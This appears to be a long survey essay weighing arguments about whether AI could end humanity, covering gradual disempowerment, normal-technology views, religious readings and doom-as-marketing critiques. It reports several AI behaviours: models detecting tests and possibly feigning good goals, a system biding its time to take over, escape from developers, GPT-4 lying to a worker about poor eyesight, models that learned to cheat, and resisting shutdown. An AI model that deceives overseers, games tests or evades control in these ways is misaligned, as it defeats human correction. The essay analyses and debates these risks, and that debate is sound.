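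Another doubt is whether an AI would have a motive to end humanity. In Centrum.cz's Czech article *Experti popsali, jak by AI mohla vyhubit lidstvo*, Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey says that a truly clever AI would see that it depends on people for energy, materials, cooling and data. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, answers in the same article that billions of superintelligent agents competing for resources would leave people as collateral damage. The robots in *AI 2027* are a more direct answer to Rogoyski, because dependence protects people only while it lasts, and a patient system could work to end it. However, a robot economy takes years to build in full view, which gives people time to object.

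If misaligned goals usually show themselves in testing while a system is still weak, developers can correct them and try again, and the argument that they get only one attempt becomes much weaker. Coxon himself calls the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face a "warning shot", and thinks it made agreements between companies more likely. People who believe advanced AI could end humanity reply that a strategic system has reason to behave well until it can win, and that correcting the visible faults may teach it to hide the others. Coxon told Axios that models already know when someone is testing them, and that they think about it. Good test results could therefore mean either that a system has good goals or that it is pretending to have them.

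This reply is serious, but it fits almost any observation, because bad behaviour shows misalignment and good behaviour is what a clever misaligned system would display. It supports the claim that advanced AI could end humanity, since nobody can yet rule out the bad explanation. To show that it almost certainly would, Yudkowsky and Soares would need a positive reason to think that training nearly always produces lethal goals. They offer a comparison with evolution, but evolution produced only one species of this sort, with no engineers watching and no way to stop halfway and start again.

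## The view that AI could do grave harm without one final event

The argument that engineers get only one attempt assumes a moment when a machine first becomes able to take control. Some researchers think AI could ruin humanity without such a moment. In one version, many ordinary harms weaken society until it can no longer withstand a shock. In another, people gradually hand over their work and decisions to AI until nothing important depends on humans. Two prominent sceptics also expect serious harm from AI, but don't think it will end the world.

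### Many small harms and one shock

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that Timnit Gebru's concerns about the harm AI systems already do were not as "existentially serious" as his own worries about extinction. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) treats this remark as typical of a division between the two concerns, which she thinks is mistaken.

In the usual picture, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, kills everyone or permanently cripples civilisation. Under her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions wears down society's ability to recover, until some triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Society may partly recover between disruptions but grows more fragile overall. She compares this with climate change, where no single emission does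 much harm.

Her example, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The name comes from the initials of its harms: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Propagandists use AI to tailor lies to each person, until people can hardly tell whether a document, or even a message from a friend, is real. Criminals break into networked household devices and use them to attack power grids, while small laboratories with little expertise develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch everyone, and people start to censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

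In this scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people riot. After years of disinformation, the public is too divided and distrustful for anyone to restore order easily. AI systems in hospitals and communications networks fail under the strain. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

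This story does have a final event, the blackout, but it explains little of the damage, because the same attack would do less harm in a society where people had savings and trusted their government. In October 2026, Arc Digital repeated the charge that doom talk distracts from present harms. If Kasirzadeh is right, that charge is weaker, because present harms are one route to catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh's scenario makes a global catastrophe easy to imagine, but it gives much less reason to expect an existential one, because it is less clear why the collapse would be permanent. She answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. But those economies also recovered. She answers the complaint that nobody could track so many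 interacting harms by saying that researchers should build monitoring systems and simulations, and she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie.

### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humans could lose power without any sudden failure. This could happen even if no AI system plots against anyone and each does exactly what its owner asks. Companies, officials and consumers keep choosing whatever works better or costs less, which is increasingly a machine.

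They begin by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people deliberately control them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The more important part, they think, is that these institutions need people's work and cooperation, so they can't neglect people completely. This need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

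A customer can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and she earns enough to afford it. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and about 70% is consumer spending. If AI does almost every job better and more cheaply, most people would no longer earn an income from wages, and companies would have less reason to produce what those people want. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved to others, but AI could take over those too. Companies that insist on human decisions would lose business to competitors that let AI decide. Young people would also have less reason to spend years learning a skill that a machine may soon have.

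Signs of harm could appear late, since wages in a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. In the milder outcome, people live well on investments or state payments but have little influence over the economy. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and even necessities become unaffordable.

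Beliefs and customs have also always needed people to carry them, and a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what circulates, harmful ideas could outlast the communities they damage. An early and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, and their accounts became training data for later models. Other companies' models now reproduce the character after a few lines of prompting.

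Rulers need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, which is partly why states built schools and extended the vote. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders, and a population can revolt. A government that taxed AI companies and relied on automated surveillance and weapons would need much less from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare it with states that live on oil revenue, where rulers can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and give less attention to everyone else. The comparison is useful but doesn't prove their conclusion. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one, so institutions can outlast the need that helped create them. But even an oil state needs people to run it, unlike a fully automated one.

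Using one institution to correct another, though an obvious defence, can make things worse. If automation takes away people's wages and the state replaces them with a basic income, people can eat, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If they ask the state to protect them from machine-made propaganda, officials gain power over what people read. Meanwhile, companies that profit from automation have more money for lobbying and advertising, which the tobacco industry used for decades to influence governments and the public. Friendlier laws and attitudes then help those companies automate further.

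Kulveit and colleagues consider the end state existential because people would have lost every means of reversing it. Strikes, for example, would not work if nobody needed the workers. People might eventually be unable to feed themselves, and even if they lived comfortably, they would no longer decide their own future, which counts as a loss of humanity's potential. They also quote a much bolder forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction through pollution, exhausted resources or war. In most of those cases, he expects the last people to die between 2040 and 2050.

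In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe only feedback that makes matters worse. In practice, workers organise, voters change sides and countries adopt different policies, and any of this could slow or reverse the decline. He also thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough depositors believe it.

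Kulveit's group considered whether people would notice and coordinate, and the trouble with basic income is part of their answer. But they show only how resistance could fail, not how likely that is. Resistance would be easiest at the start of the decline, when people still have their jobs and votes and still make up the army.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as "normal," meaning comparable to electricity or the internet. Those technologies changed nearly everything, but they took decades and remained under human control. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to cause collapse or to prove irrelevant.

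Their main reason is the delay between inventing something and using it. A laboratory may improve a model quickly, but someone still has to build products with it, companies have to reorganise, and laws and habits have to adjust. Electric power brought little measurable gain in productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

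People adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this caution also protects against a paperclip maximiser. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners, they argue, will switch it off and redesign it long before anyone lets such a machine run a factory. A deceptive system might deliberately pass these early tests. They regard that as an engineering problem to be solved by examining the system's internals, monitoring it and strengthening whatever it might attack.

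Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They do expect familiar harms, such as job losses in particular occupations, inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. They say these roughly match Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks but are "unlikely to be existential". They also think she relies too much on cyberattackers and other villains, and that the current path of capitalism is enough to cause the damage. However, they leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission because many of the worst scenarios involve war.

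In May 2026 the journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, addressed their question of whether AI is normal. He agreed with them about jobs, since American unemployment was below 5% and employment was rising even in some occupations that had looked vulnerable. But he thought AI's unpredictable dangers justified extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release.

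Kapoor and Narayanan replied that month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separated two arguments that readers had often treated as one. They argued that slow adoption protects workers but not the targets of an attack, because attackers can use a new capability without retraining an organisation. The danger from misuse, they said, depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from that capability. Kapoor and Narayanan expected a rough transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids poorly defended, and accepted that restricting the most advanced models might help for a while.

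This is more a clarification than a retreat, because their first essay already favoured better defences. But it makes the word "normal" less reassuring, since a technology can spread through offices at an ordinary pace and still give a few people exceptional power to do harm.

### Competition and the speed of the end

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, civilisation stops functioning. In Kulveit's, it keeps functioning but no longer serves people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to keep serving people, though many of them badly. Slow adoption alone doesn't show which view is right, because gradual disempowerment is slow by definition. The disagreement between Kulveit's group and Narayanan and Kapoor is about the effect of competition.

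Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep people in charge because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly errors, and they predict that people will spend more and more of their work supervising machines. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that supervise closely to lose to those that don't. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for the strictest form of supervision, in which a person approves every action. They say it either becomes a formality or loses out to less safe alternatives, and they rely instead on audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

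That is reasonable while machines make mistakes that people can catch. Once supervisors rarely catch any, their salaries look like a pure cost, and Kulveit's argument becomes the stronger one. Narayanan and Kapoor may therefore be right about the next few decades, but they haven't shown what happens afterwards, and they say they don't know.

People who expect a sudden loss of control can accept much of this. A slow decline doesn't rule out a sudden one, and may make it easier. In *AI 2027*, the AI waits to kill people until robots can do their work. If society had already automated its economy and army, the AI would not have had to wait. Together, the two risks also make grave harm more likely than either does alone. If each has an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 19%.

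The group behind *AI 2027* disagrees more sharply with Narayanan and Kapoor. The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. It also objects to setting "speculative" risks aside. This is a fair objection, because a risk that may be zero may also be large. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples is an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and they kept measuring until they knew whether it would hit. Narayanan and Kapoor do want more research, but they assume that the danger comes mainly from using AI in the world rather than from developing it. A system that could escape from its developer's computers could do harm before hospitals or factories adopted it.

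### Remedies that conflict

Each account of the danger calls for a different policy, and some of the policies work against each other.

| The danger | The remedy | The drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of control | Central oversight of the most advanced AI, with strict limits on who may build it | A few companies and officials gain great power |
| Accumulating harms | Regulators in many sectors who share warnings | Nobody knows where the critical thresholds are |
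| Gradual disempowerment | Measures of human influence, required human oversight, taxes on AI revenue | Countries that hold back may fall behind those that don't |
| Misuse and inequality from a normal technology | Stronger defences and wider access to AI | Wider access could release a system nobody can control |

Kasirzadeh would combine the first two, with central oversight for advanced AI and a network of regulators like those who watch for systemic risk in finance. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this compromise will work, because restricting AI to contain a superintelligence also concentrates the power they fear people will abuse. They would rather pay people to find security flaws in hospital and government systems, screen orders for synthetic biology and track dangerous materials. These measures would help even if the attacker used no AI. But they require many agencies to cooperate over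 years, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government is bad at this.

Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful about their own proposals. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it. They think nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the decline. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which maps several routes to disaster, likewise leaves much of the work on this one until after AI has spread. Governments would then have to manage AI's place in society and make sure that people who lose their jobs can still meet their basic needs.

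Policymakers can plan for grave harm with or without one final event. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) warns that some future AI systems may be uncontrollable, but it also describes AI risks as systemic, arising from the way capabilities, institutions and infrastructure interact. It contrasts these risks with the separate technologies that arms control was meant to govern. Some measures would help in either case. Kapoor and Narayanan say that people on both sides of the debate over whether AI is a "normal" technology support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. As of May 2026, they had not yet seen concrete federal action on any of these.

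## The view that AI doom retells a religious story

Most of the dispute so far has been about what AI will do, but some scholars of religion and culture ask why people tell the story of AI's future in the form they do. They answer that the plot comes from ancient Jewish and Christian writers, and that engineers have given God's role to a machine. Most of these scholars offer this as an explanation of how people think. Ruby Thelot also concludes from the resemblance that policymakers should give the warnings less weight.

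### Heaven by way of the computer

The comparison owes most to Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular science books about robots.

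His ancient sources include three Jewish works outside the Hebrew Bible (1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch), the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation. In these texts, God has settled in advance how history will go. Good people suffer because evil has power over the world, but God will soon defeat it and establish a new kingdom. Sinful bodies can't live there, so the saved will receive glorified ones, like those of angels.

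Geraci's modern sources are mainly four books: Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) says that the body takes the place of evil in these books. It learns slowly, forgets quickly and then dies, which Moravec called a "wanton loss of knowledge and function". Moravec and Kurzweil expect people to escape the body by copying their minds into machines, where they can live for ever. They think that enough computing power will even bring back the dead, as simulations so detailed that they count as the same people. A law of history replaces God's plan, because Kurzweil thinks that exponential progress is built into evolution and technology, so nobody has to make the new world happen.

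In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the old world ends and the New Jerusalem appears. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, see the same two stages in the belief that technology will first create a paradise on Earth and then end biological life.

Kurzweil would probably not object to the comparison with religion. He has called his work a "spiritual quest", and when an Associated Press reporter asked whether AI was his religion, he eventually said yes (Fauria, 2025, *AI apocalypse?*).

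Geraci has better evidence that the two stories are alike than that one descends from the other. To show descent, he points to Japan, where factories introducing their first robots often held rituals with Shinto priests, and workers gave the machines flowers. He argues that different religions produce different attitudes to robots, but Japan and the United States differ in many other ways too. Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, calls the wish to transform human existence "ancient and transcultural", in which case Moravec need not have got it from Revelation. Ali, in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"*, traces the fear of AI to a modern racial anxiety with older religious roots, and criticises Geraci for leaving race out. Since scholars can trace the same idea to several origins, it is risky to rely heavily on any one of them.

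A larger difficulty in applying Geraci's work to AI doom is that Moravec and Kurzweil promised salvation, while people who expect AI to kill everyone do not. The promise of salvation is faithful to the old genre. As the historian Domenico Agostini told Fauria, "in the ancient world, apocalyptic is not negative". Geraci's parallels therefore don't automatically apply to people who predict AI doom.

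Some scholars use one term for both the belief that technology will bring a golden age and the belief that it will destroy the human race. Crockford (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, calls both "technological millenarianism" and says she is using the word loosely. By that definition, belief in AI doom is millenarian, but so is any prediction that a technology will cause human extinction, including a correct one.

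### A conference and a forum

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied the hope and the fear by observing people who felt them. Her first example was a two-day transhumanist conference in Britain in 2016, where she counted about sixty people, roughly four men to every woman. One speaker told them they had an urgent duty to end suffering in all sentient beings, partly by altering the brain so that people would be happier from birth. When somebody raised *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that drugs its lower classes into contentment, the speaker replied that happier people would be more active and go out to explore. Attendees spoke of the Earth as disposable because they thought humanity's future lay among the stars. When Singler suggested that their search for the ultimate good sounded rather like talk about God, they strongly denied it.

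Her second example was LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded. In a 2016 survey of the forum, 84% of those who answered a question about religion held no religious views. In 2010 a member called Roko proposed that a future superintelligence, built to do as much good as possible, might punish everyone who had known it could exist and had failed to help create it. It could do this even after they died by torturing simulated copies of them. Just hearing the idea would put a person at risk, so people named it Roko's Basilisk, after the monster whose glance was fatal. Epstein, in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, calls it "AI hell". Yudkowsky banned the topic and said the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. Other members recognised the idea from Sunday school, or from Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is the safer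 bet because the penalty for being wrong is infinite.

Singler traces both moods to anxiety, even the hopeful one, because people who long for a world without suffering are distressed by the world as it is. Her theory of the fear adapts an idea from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who explained disgust at dirt as a reaction to "matter out of place". Singler suggests that AI disturbs people as "mind out of place", a mind where they don't expect to find one.

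Her observations show that committed atheists can reinvent hell without meaning to. They are much less informative about the argument that AI will cause human extinction. Roko's machine aims to help humanity, keeps its victims in existence to punish them, and gives everyone a reason to build it faster. Yudkowsky fears a machine that is indifferent to people and kills them, and he thinks it should never exist. He also tried to stop the Basilisk from spreading, which suggests that it was not his doctrine. A single conference and a forum thread also cannot show how common such feelings are among people who work on AI.

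### Thelot's six stages

Thelot, unlike Geraci, applies the religious reading directly to people who fear AI. Thelot finds six stages in most millenarian stories and matches each to something in the AI debate.

| Stage | In millenarian stories | In Thelot's version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | The present world is corrupt and disappointing | Human bodies are imperfect and human intelligence is under threat |
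| Prophecy | A warning tells people to prepare | AI will free people from their mortal bodies |
| Tribulation | War, famine or collapse leaves only the worthy | People lose their jobs and society is upended |
| Existential risk | Humanity's survival is at stake | A misaligned superintelligence could end humanity |
| Intervention | A god, or some last-minute breakthrough, saves people | A technologist solves the alignment problem |
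| Utopia | A perfect age begins | Abundance, life on other planets, and minds that live for ever as software |

The test is whether these stages fit the argument that Yudkowsky and Soares make, in which a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone.

The soiled state of the religious story doesn't fit the argument for AI doom, which can be made without assuming that the present world is bad. The warning has force mainly because people think this world is worth keeping. Kurzweil's argument depends on seeing the body as a prison, while Yudkowsky and Soares's depends only on the claim that developers can't control what they are building.

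Warnings of AI doom partly resemble prophecy. Coxon's thread was a warning and a call to act, and Fauria describes Hinton as "like a modern-day prophet". But a flood forecast can also warn people and call on them to act. In Thelot's version for AI, the prophecy is a promise of freedom from the body, made by people who want to build superintelligence.

The argument doesn't require a tribulation either. Unemployment and unrest may come first, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but a misaligned system waiting for its chance would behave well. In *AI 2027*, the years before the killing are prosperous. Tribulation in religious stories also serves to separate the worthy from everyone else, which a pathogen that kills the whole species would not do.

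The stage of existential risk fits AI doom, but it would fit any warning about extinction. Thelot's examples for her general scheme include an approaching asteroid, which scientists work out how to divert at the last second. Asteroids are real, and astronomers do look for ways to divert them. Since the scheme fits real hazards as well as imaginary ones, it can't be used to determine which kind AI is.

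The intervention stage describes some AI companies uncomfortably well, including Anthropic as Coxon portrayed it. Max Tegmark, the physicist who helped organise the 2023 pause letter, told Fauria that the heads of the four big American AI companies were "modern-day prophets", each explaining that AI is so dangerous that he has to build it himself. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the companies as saviours and ask governments for a ban. Thelot's general scheme could include a ban too, because she counts a change in how people regulate a technology as an intervention. But this makes the stage broad enough to cover almost any response to the danger.

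The comparison fails over utopia. In the argument for AI doom, the default outcome is that everyone dies and nothing better follows, an ending that Anders called a naked apocalypse. Thelot writes that in both stories the cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise". But Yudkowsky and Soares believe that people can prevent the catastrophe by not building the machine, whereas someone who expects the Last Judgment can repent but can't prevent it. They also believe that the catastrophe would permanently rule out any paradise.

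Thelot makes the six stages look like one story by combining the views of two groups. The soiled state, the prophecy and the utopia come from those who want to build superintelligence, and the existential risk comes from those who fear it. Some people belong to both groups. Amodei warns of disaster and promises a wonderful world if all goes well, so most of the scheme fits him. Tegmark also fears superintelligence but doesn't share the builders' faith, and says the scientific case for ideas like Kurzweil's is "in no way stronger than the case for a religious afterlife".

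### What an origin can prove

Thelot concludes from the similarities that the warnings are "of less concern in the making of policy", and values them mainly as a sign of old, buried fears. Even if all six stages had fitted, this inference would be an example of what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had grown from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked his theory because it sounded like Genesis. The resemblance was real, but astronomers came to accept a later version of the theory, the Big Bang, because of what they observed.

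The origin of a belief is sometimes relevant. If a man thinks his house is on fire only because he dreamt it, his neighbours have no reason to believe him. A bad origin removes the support that a person's word would otherwise give a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false or weaken any other support for it.

An example with invented figures shows how much a religious origin could weaken a warning. Suppose that one new technology in twenty is deadly, and that experts raise the alarm about 90% of the deadly ones and 5% of the harmless ones. An alarm then raises the chance that a technology is deadly from 5% to about 49%. Now suppose that experts grew up on apocalyptic stories and therefore raise the alarm about 60% of the harmless ones too. The same alarm now raises the chance only from 5% to about 7%, which makes it almost worthless as evidence. But it still doesn't make the danger less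 likely than it was before anyone spoke. It would do that only if experts raised the alarm more often about harmless technologies than about deadly ones.

Thelot's point therefore has some force against people who believe in AI doom because so many insiders do. It also has some force against estimates that rest on judgment, such as Hubinger's "over 10%", since nobody can check a judgment for religious influence. It has almost no force against the argument itself, because anyone can examine whether a machine with nearly any goal would have reason to avoid being switched off, and the answer doesn't depend on who first asked.

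Two years before Thelot's essay, the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan accepted in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* that AI debates echo Christian ones, but denied that the echoes make the risks any less real. He had a stake in the answer, since he was a visiting researcher at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. But he pointed out that opponents of climate science call climate scientists religious fanatics too. If resembling religion were enough to dismiss a warning, climate scientists' warnings could be dismissed as well.

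Moynihan traces this style of attack to an older quarrel. In 1949 the philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress was Christian hope for the end of time in disguise, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that as the end kept failing to arrive, people gradually came to see history as their own work, and belief in progress replaced the failed prophecy. He thought the idea of progress was sound, but that people expected too much of it, such as an answer to what history is for, because religion had taught them to expect one. Moynihan suspects that something similar is happening to the idea of existential risk.

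His main reply to the religious reading, however, is that apocalypse and extinction are nearly opposites. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe by giving the wicked what they deserve and showing that all the suffering had a point. Extinction ends that order, since the universe carries on with nobody left to care about right and wrong. Moynihan (2020), in *Existential risk and human extinction*, argues that people could hardly conceive of such an end before the Enlightenment, because they assumed that a moral universe would never lose a species for good. Geology, the study of populations and the mathematics of probability made the idea possible. If he is right, Revelation doesn't describe extinction, so Yudkowsky and Soares can't have taken their ending from it.

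The distinction between apocalypse and extinction works better for the ending itself than for the stories people tell beforehand. Extinction would make history meaningless, but the belief that one's own generation will decide whether it happens gives history a great deal of meaning. Coxon's former colleagues place themselves in such a story when they talk of the "endgame" and "crunch time for humanity". Moynihan concedes that traces of apocalypse can "subtly contaminate" the newer idea of extinction, and that he probably stretched it himself at the end of his 2020 book.

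### Where the old story may mislead

A familiar plot spreads easily, and this much of the religious reading is convincing. In Geraci's survey, 30% of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one of the books he studied. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a nanotechnology bill, and Geraci credits Kurzweil and other advocates with doubling federal spending on the field. Geraci thinks the advocates' promises deserve attention "whether or not they are plausible", because they shape what people fund. Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, add that groups predicting salvation have flourished in times of social stress. So the popularity of the AI story, hopeful or frightening, is poor evidence that it is true.

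The resemblance can also suggest which steps in the argument people accept too easily, such as the assumption that the machine would be immensely powerful. Late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham worried about a God who could do anything, and they distinguished what he actually does from everything he could do. Moynihan sees a similar distinction between aligned and unaligned superintelligence. People whose culture has imagined an all-powerful mind for centuries may readily assume that a computer could have the same powers. The remedy is to ask, at each step in a takeover story, what the system would need and how long the step would take. For example, even if a system designed a pathogen brilliantly, someone would still have to grow it and test whether it spreads.

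Another similarity is the single decisive day, which appears both in religious stories and in the claim that engineers will get only one attempt to make advanced AI safe. That claim may be correct, but its supporters need to argue that AI capability will cross a clear line. Kasirzadeh describes disasters with no such line, and so does Kulveit's group.

Moynihan worries most about the belief that an aligned superintelligence would bring history to a perfect, permanent end. If paradise is within reach and extinction is the alternative, almost any gamble looks reasonable, including a race to build superintelligence before somebody worse does. This reasoning tempts people who are building superintelligence more than people who want to prevent it.

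Hughes had proposed a more general check in 2008. *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats* lists the mistakes typical of millenarian thinking: overestimating a catastrophic risk, underestimating it, and becoming fatalistic about reducing it. He wanted people to look for these mistakes in their own thinking and then assess the risk on the evidence, while keeping the energy that such beliefs produce. The list also applies to optimists, because someone who is sure technology will save the world has little reason to take precautions with it.

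## The view that talk of AI doom serves the companies that build AI

While Thelot traces the warnings to religious ideas, other critics attribute them to financial motives. Many of the people who warn that AI could end the world also own, run or work for the companies that build it, and their warnings make the product seem extraordinarily powerful to the public.

These critics claim that talk of doom advertises AI, helps the largest companies get the rules they want, and takes attention from harm that AI already does. They often don't separate these three claims, though any of them could be true without the others. A warning could also have all three effects even if the person giving it was sincere.

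### A product that could end the world

In 2021, Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, gave the advertising claim its best-known name, "criti-hype". This is criticism that accepts a company's boasts and changes only the tone. The critic agrees with the salesman that a technology will transform everything, but calls this terrible instead of wonderful. The audience hears from both that the technology works, and nobody checks whether it does. Vinsel mainly criticized academics and journalists, but the Vice podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, which had him as a guest, applied the criticism to people with something to sell.

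Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in February 2023 that the move to a world with superintelligence was perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in human history. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* says "the paranoia is the marketing" and treats Altman's sentence as a sales strategy.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make the fullest case in *The AI Con* (2025). They object above all to "p(doom)", insiders' shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. They begin with a meeting in Washington in late 2023, at which Senator Chuck Schumer asked researchers, executives, investors and civil-rights groups for their figures, which ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna think such numbers come from fantasy and only look like measurements. They call the language of p(doom) "a ruse" that fills people with awe at the builders' supposedly world-ending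 technology. This awe helps sell AI because, in their account, hype works through the fear of missing out. A manager who believes that AI could overthrow humanity will easily believe that it can run a call centre and that a competitor will use it first.

Start-ups depend more than most businesses on people believing a story about the future, because their investors pay now for profits that may come in ten years. Jacobin's *Don't Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) therefore treats hype as a structural part of the American economy. In Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality*, Bender says companies use the term "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

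Safety documents can also be exaggerated. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card, a report on a model's training, tests and failures. The card described how GPT-4 had persuaded a hired worker to solve an online puzzle meant to block bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has often retold the story. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), OpenAI's account left out the human testers' prompts and interventions. The article suggests that companies volunteer such stories because they are more effective than any paid advertisement could be. Nobody required OpenAI to publish this story or omit the testers' role in 2023, though since January 2026 a California law has required developers to report on their most advanced new models.

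### Whether fear sells

If talk of AI doom were mainly advertising, the companies with the most to sell would use it most. They would put it in their pitches to investors, who would pay more after hearing it.

AI companies differ sharply over talk of doom. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, complained in January 2026 that stories of doom were doing damage. Critics have said that Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work, will destroy the world. Its founders, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), argued against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* rather than treat the criticism as free publicity.

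Fear was not prominent in Anthropic's pitch to investors either. When the company raised $13 billion in September 2025, its announcement emphasised 300,000 business customers and annualised revenue that had grown from about $1 billion to over $5 billion in eight months. It mentioned safety research but not extinction. In February 2026 investors put in another $30 billion, at a valuation of $380 billion. The warnings evidently didn't deter them, but revenue growth alone can explain the valuation. Warnings in the prospectus for a public share offering would be harder to interpret, because American law requires a company to list its risks there.

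Lennard (2026) acknowledges in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that AI shares fell in September 2026, at the height of the warnings. A few days of trading prove little, since oil prices and interest rates also move markets, but if the warnings were successful advertising, shares should have risen.

A company using these warnings as advertising would call AI dangerous and present itself as the one to trust with it. Much of what Anthropic's leaders say fits that description. But Amodei has admitted that the company accidentally trained models to cheat, and Hubinger has admitted that it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Companies don't usually advertise a product by admitting that they haven't solved its safety problems. Doom talk probably makes AI look more impressive to some buyers, but wanting to impress them doesn't explain well why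 so many people in the industry give these warnings.

### Rules that only giants can afford

The claim about regulation relies on the fact that compliance costs do not grow in proportion to a company's size. If a safety licence cost $5 million a year in tests and lawyers, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of that revenue on it, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. A large company might therefore welcome such a rule, and the risk of extinction is a powerful reason to demand one.

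In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models, and critics accused him of trying to shut out competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made a similar accusation against Anthropic in October 2025, so the charge comes from the right as well as the left.

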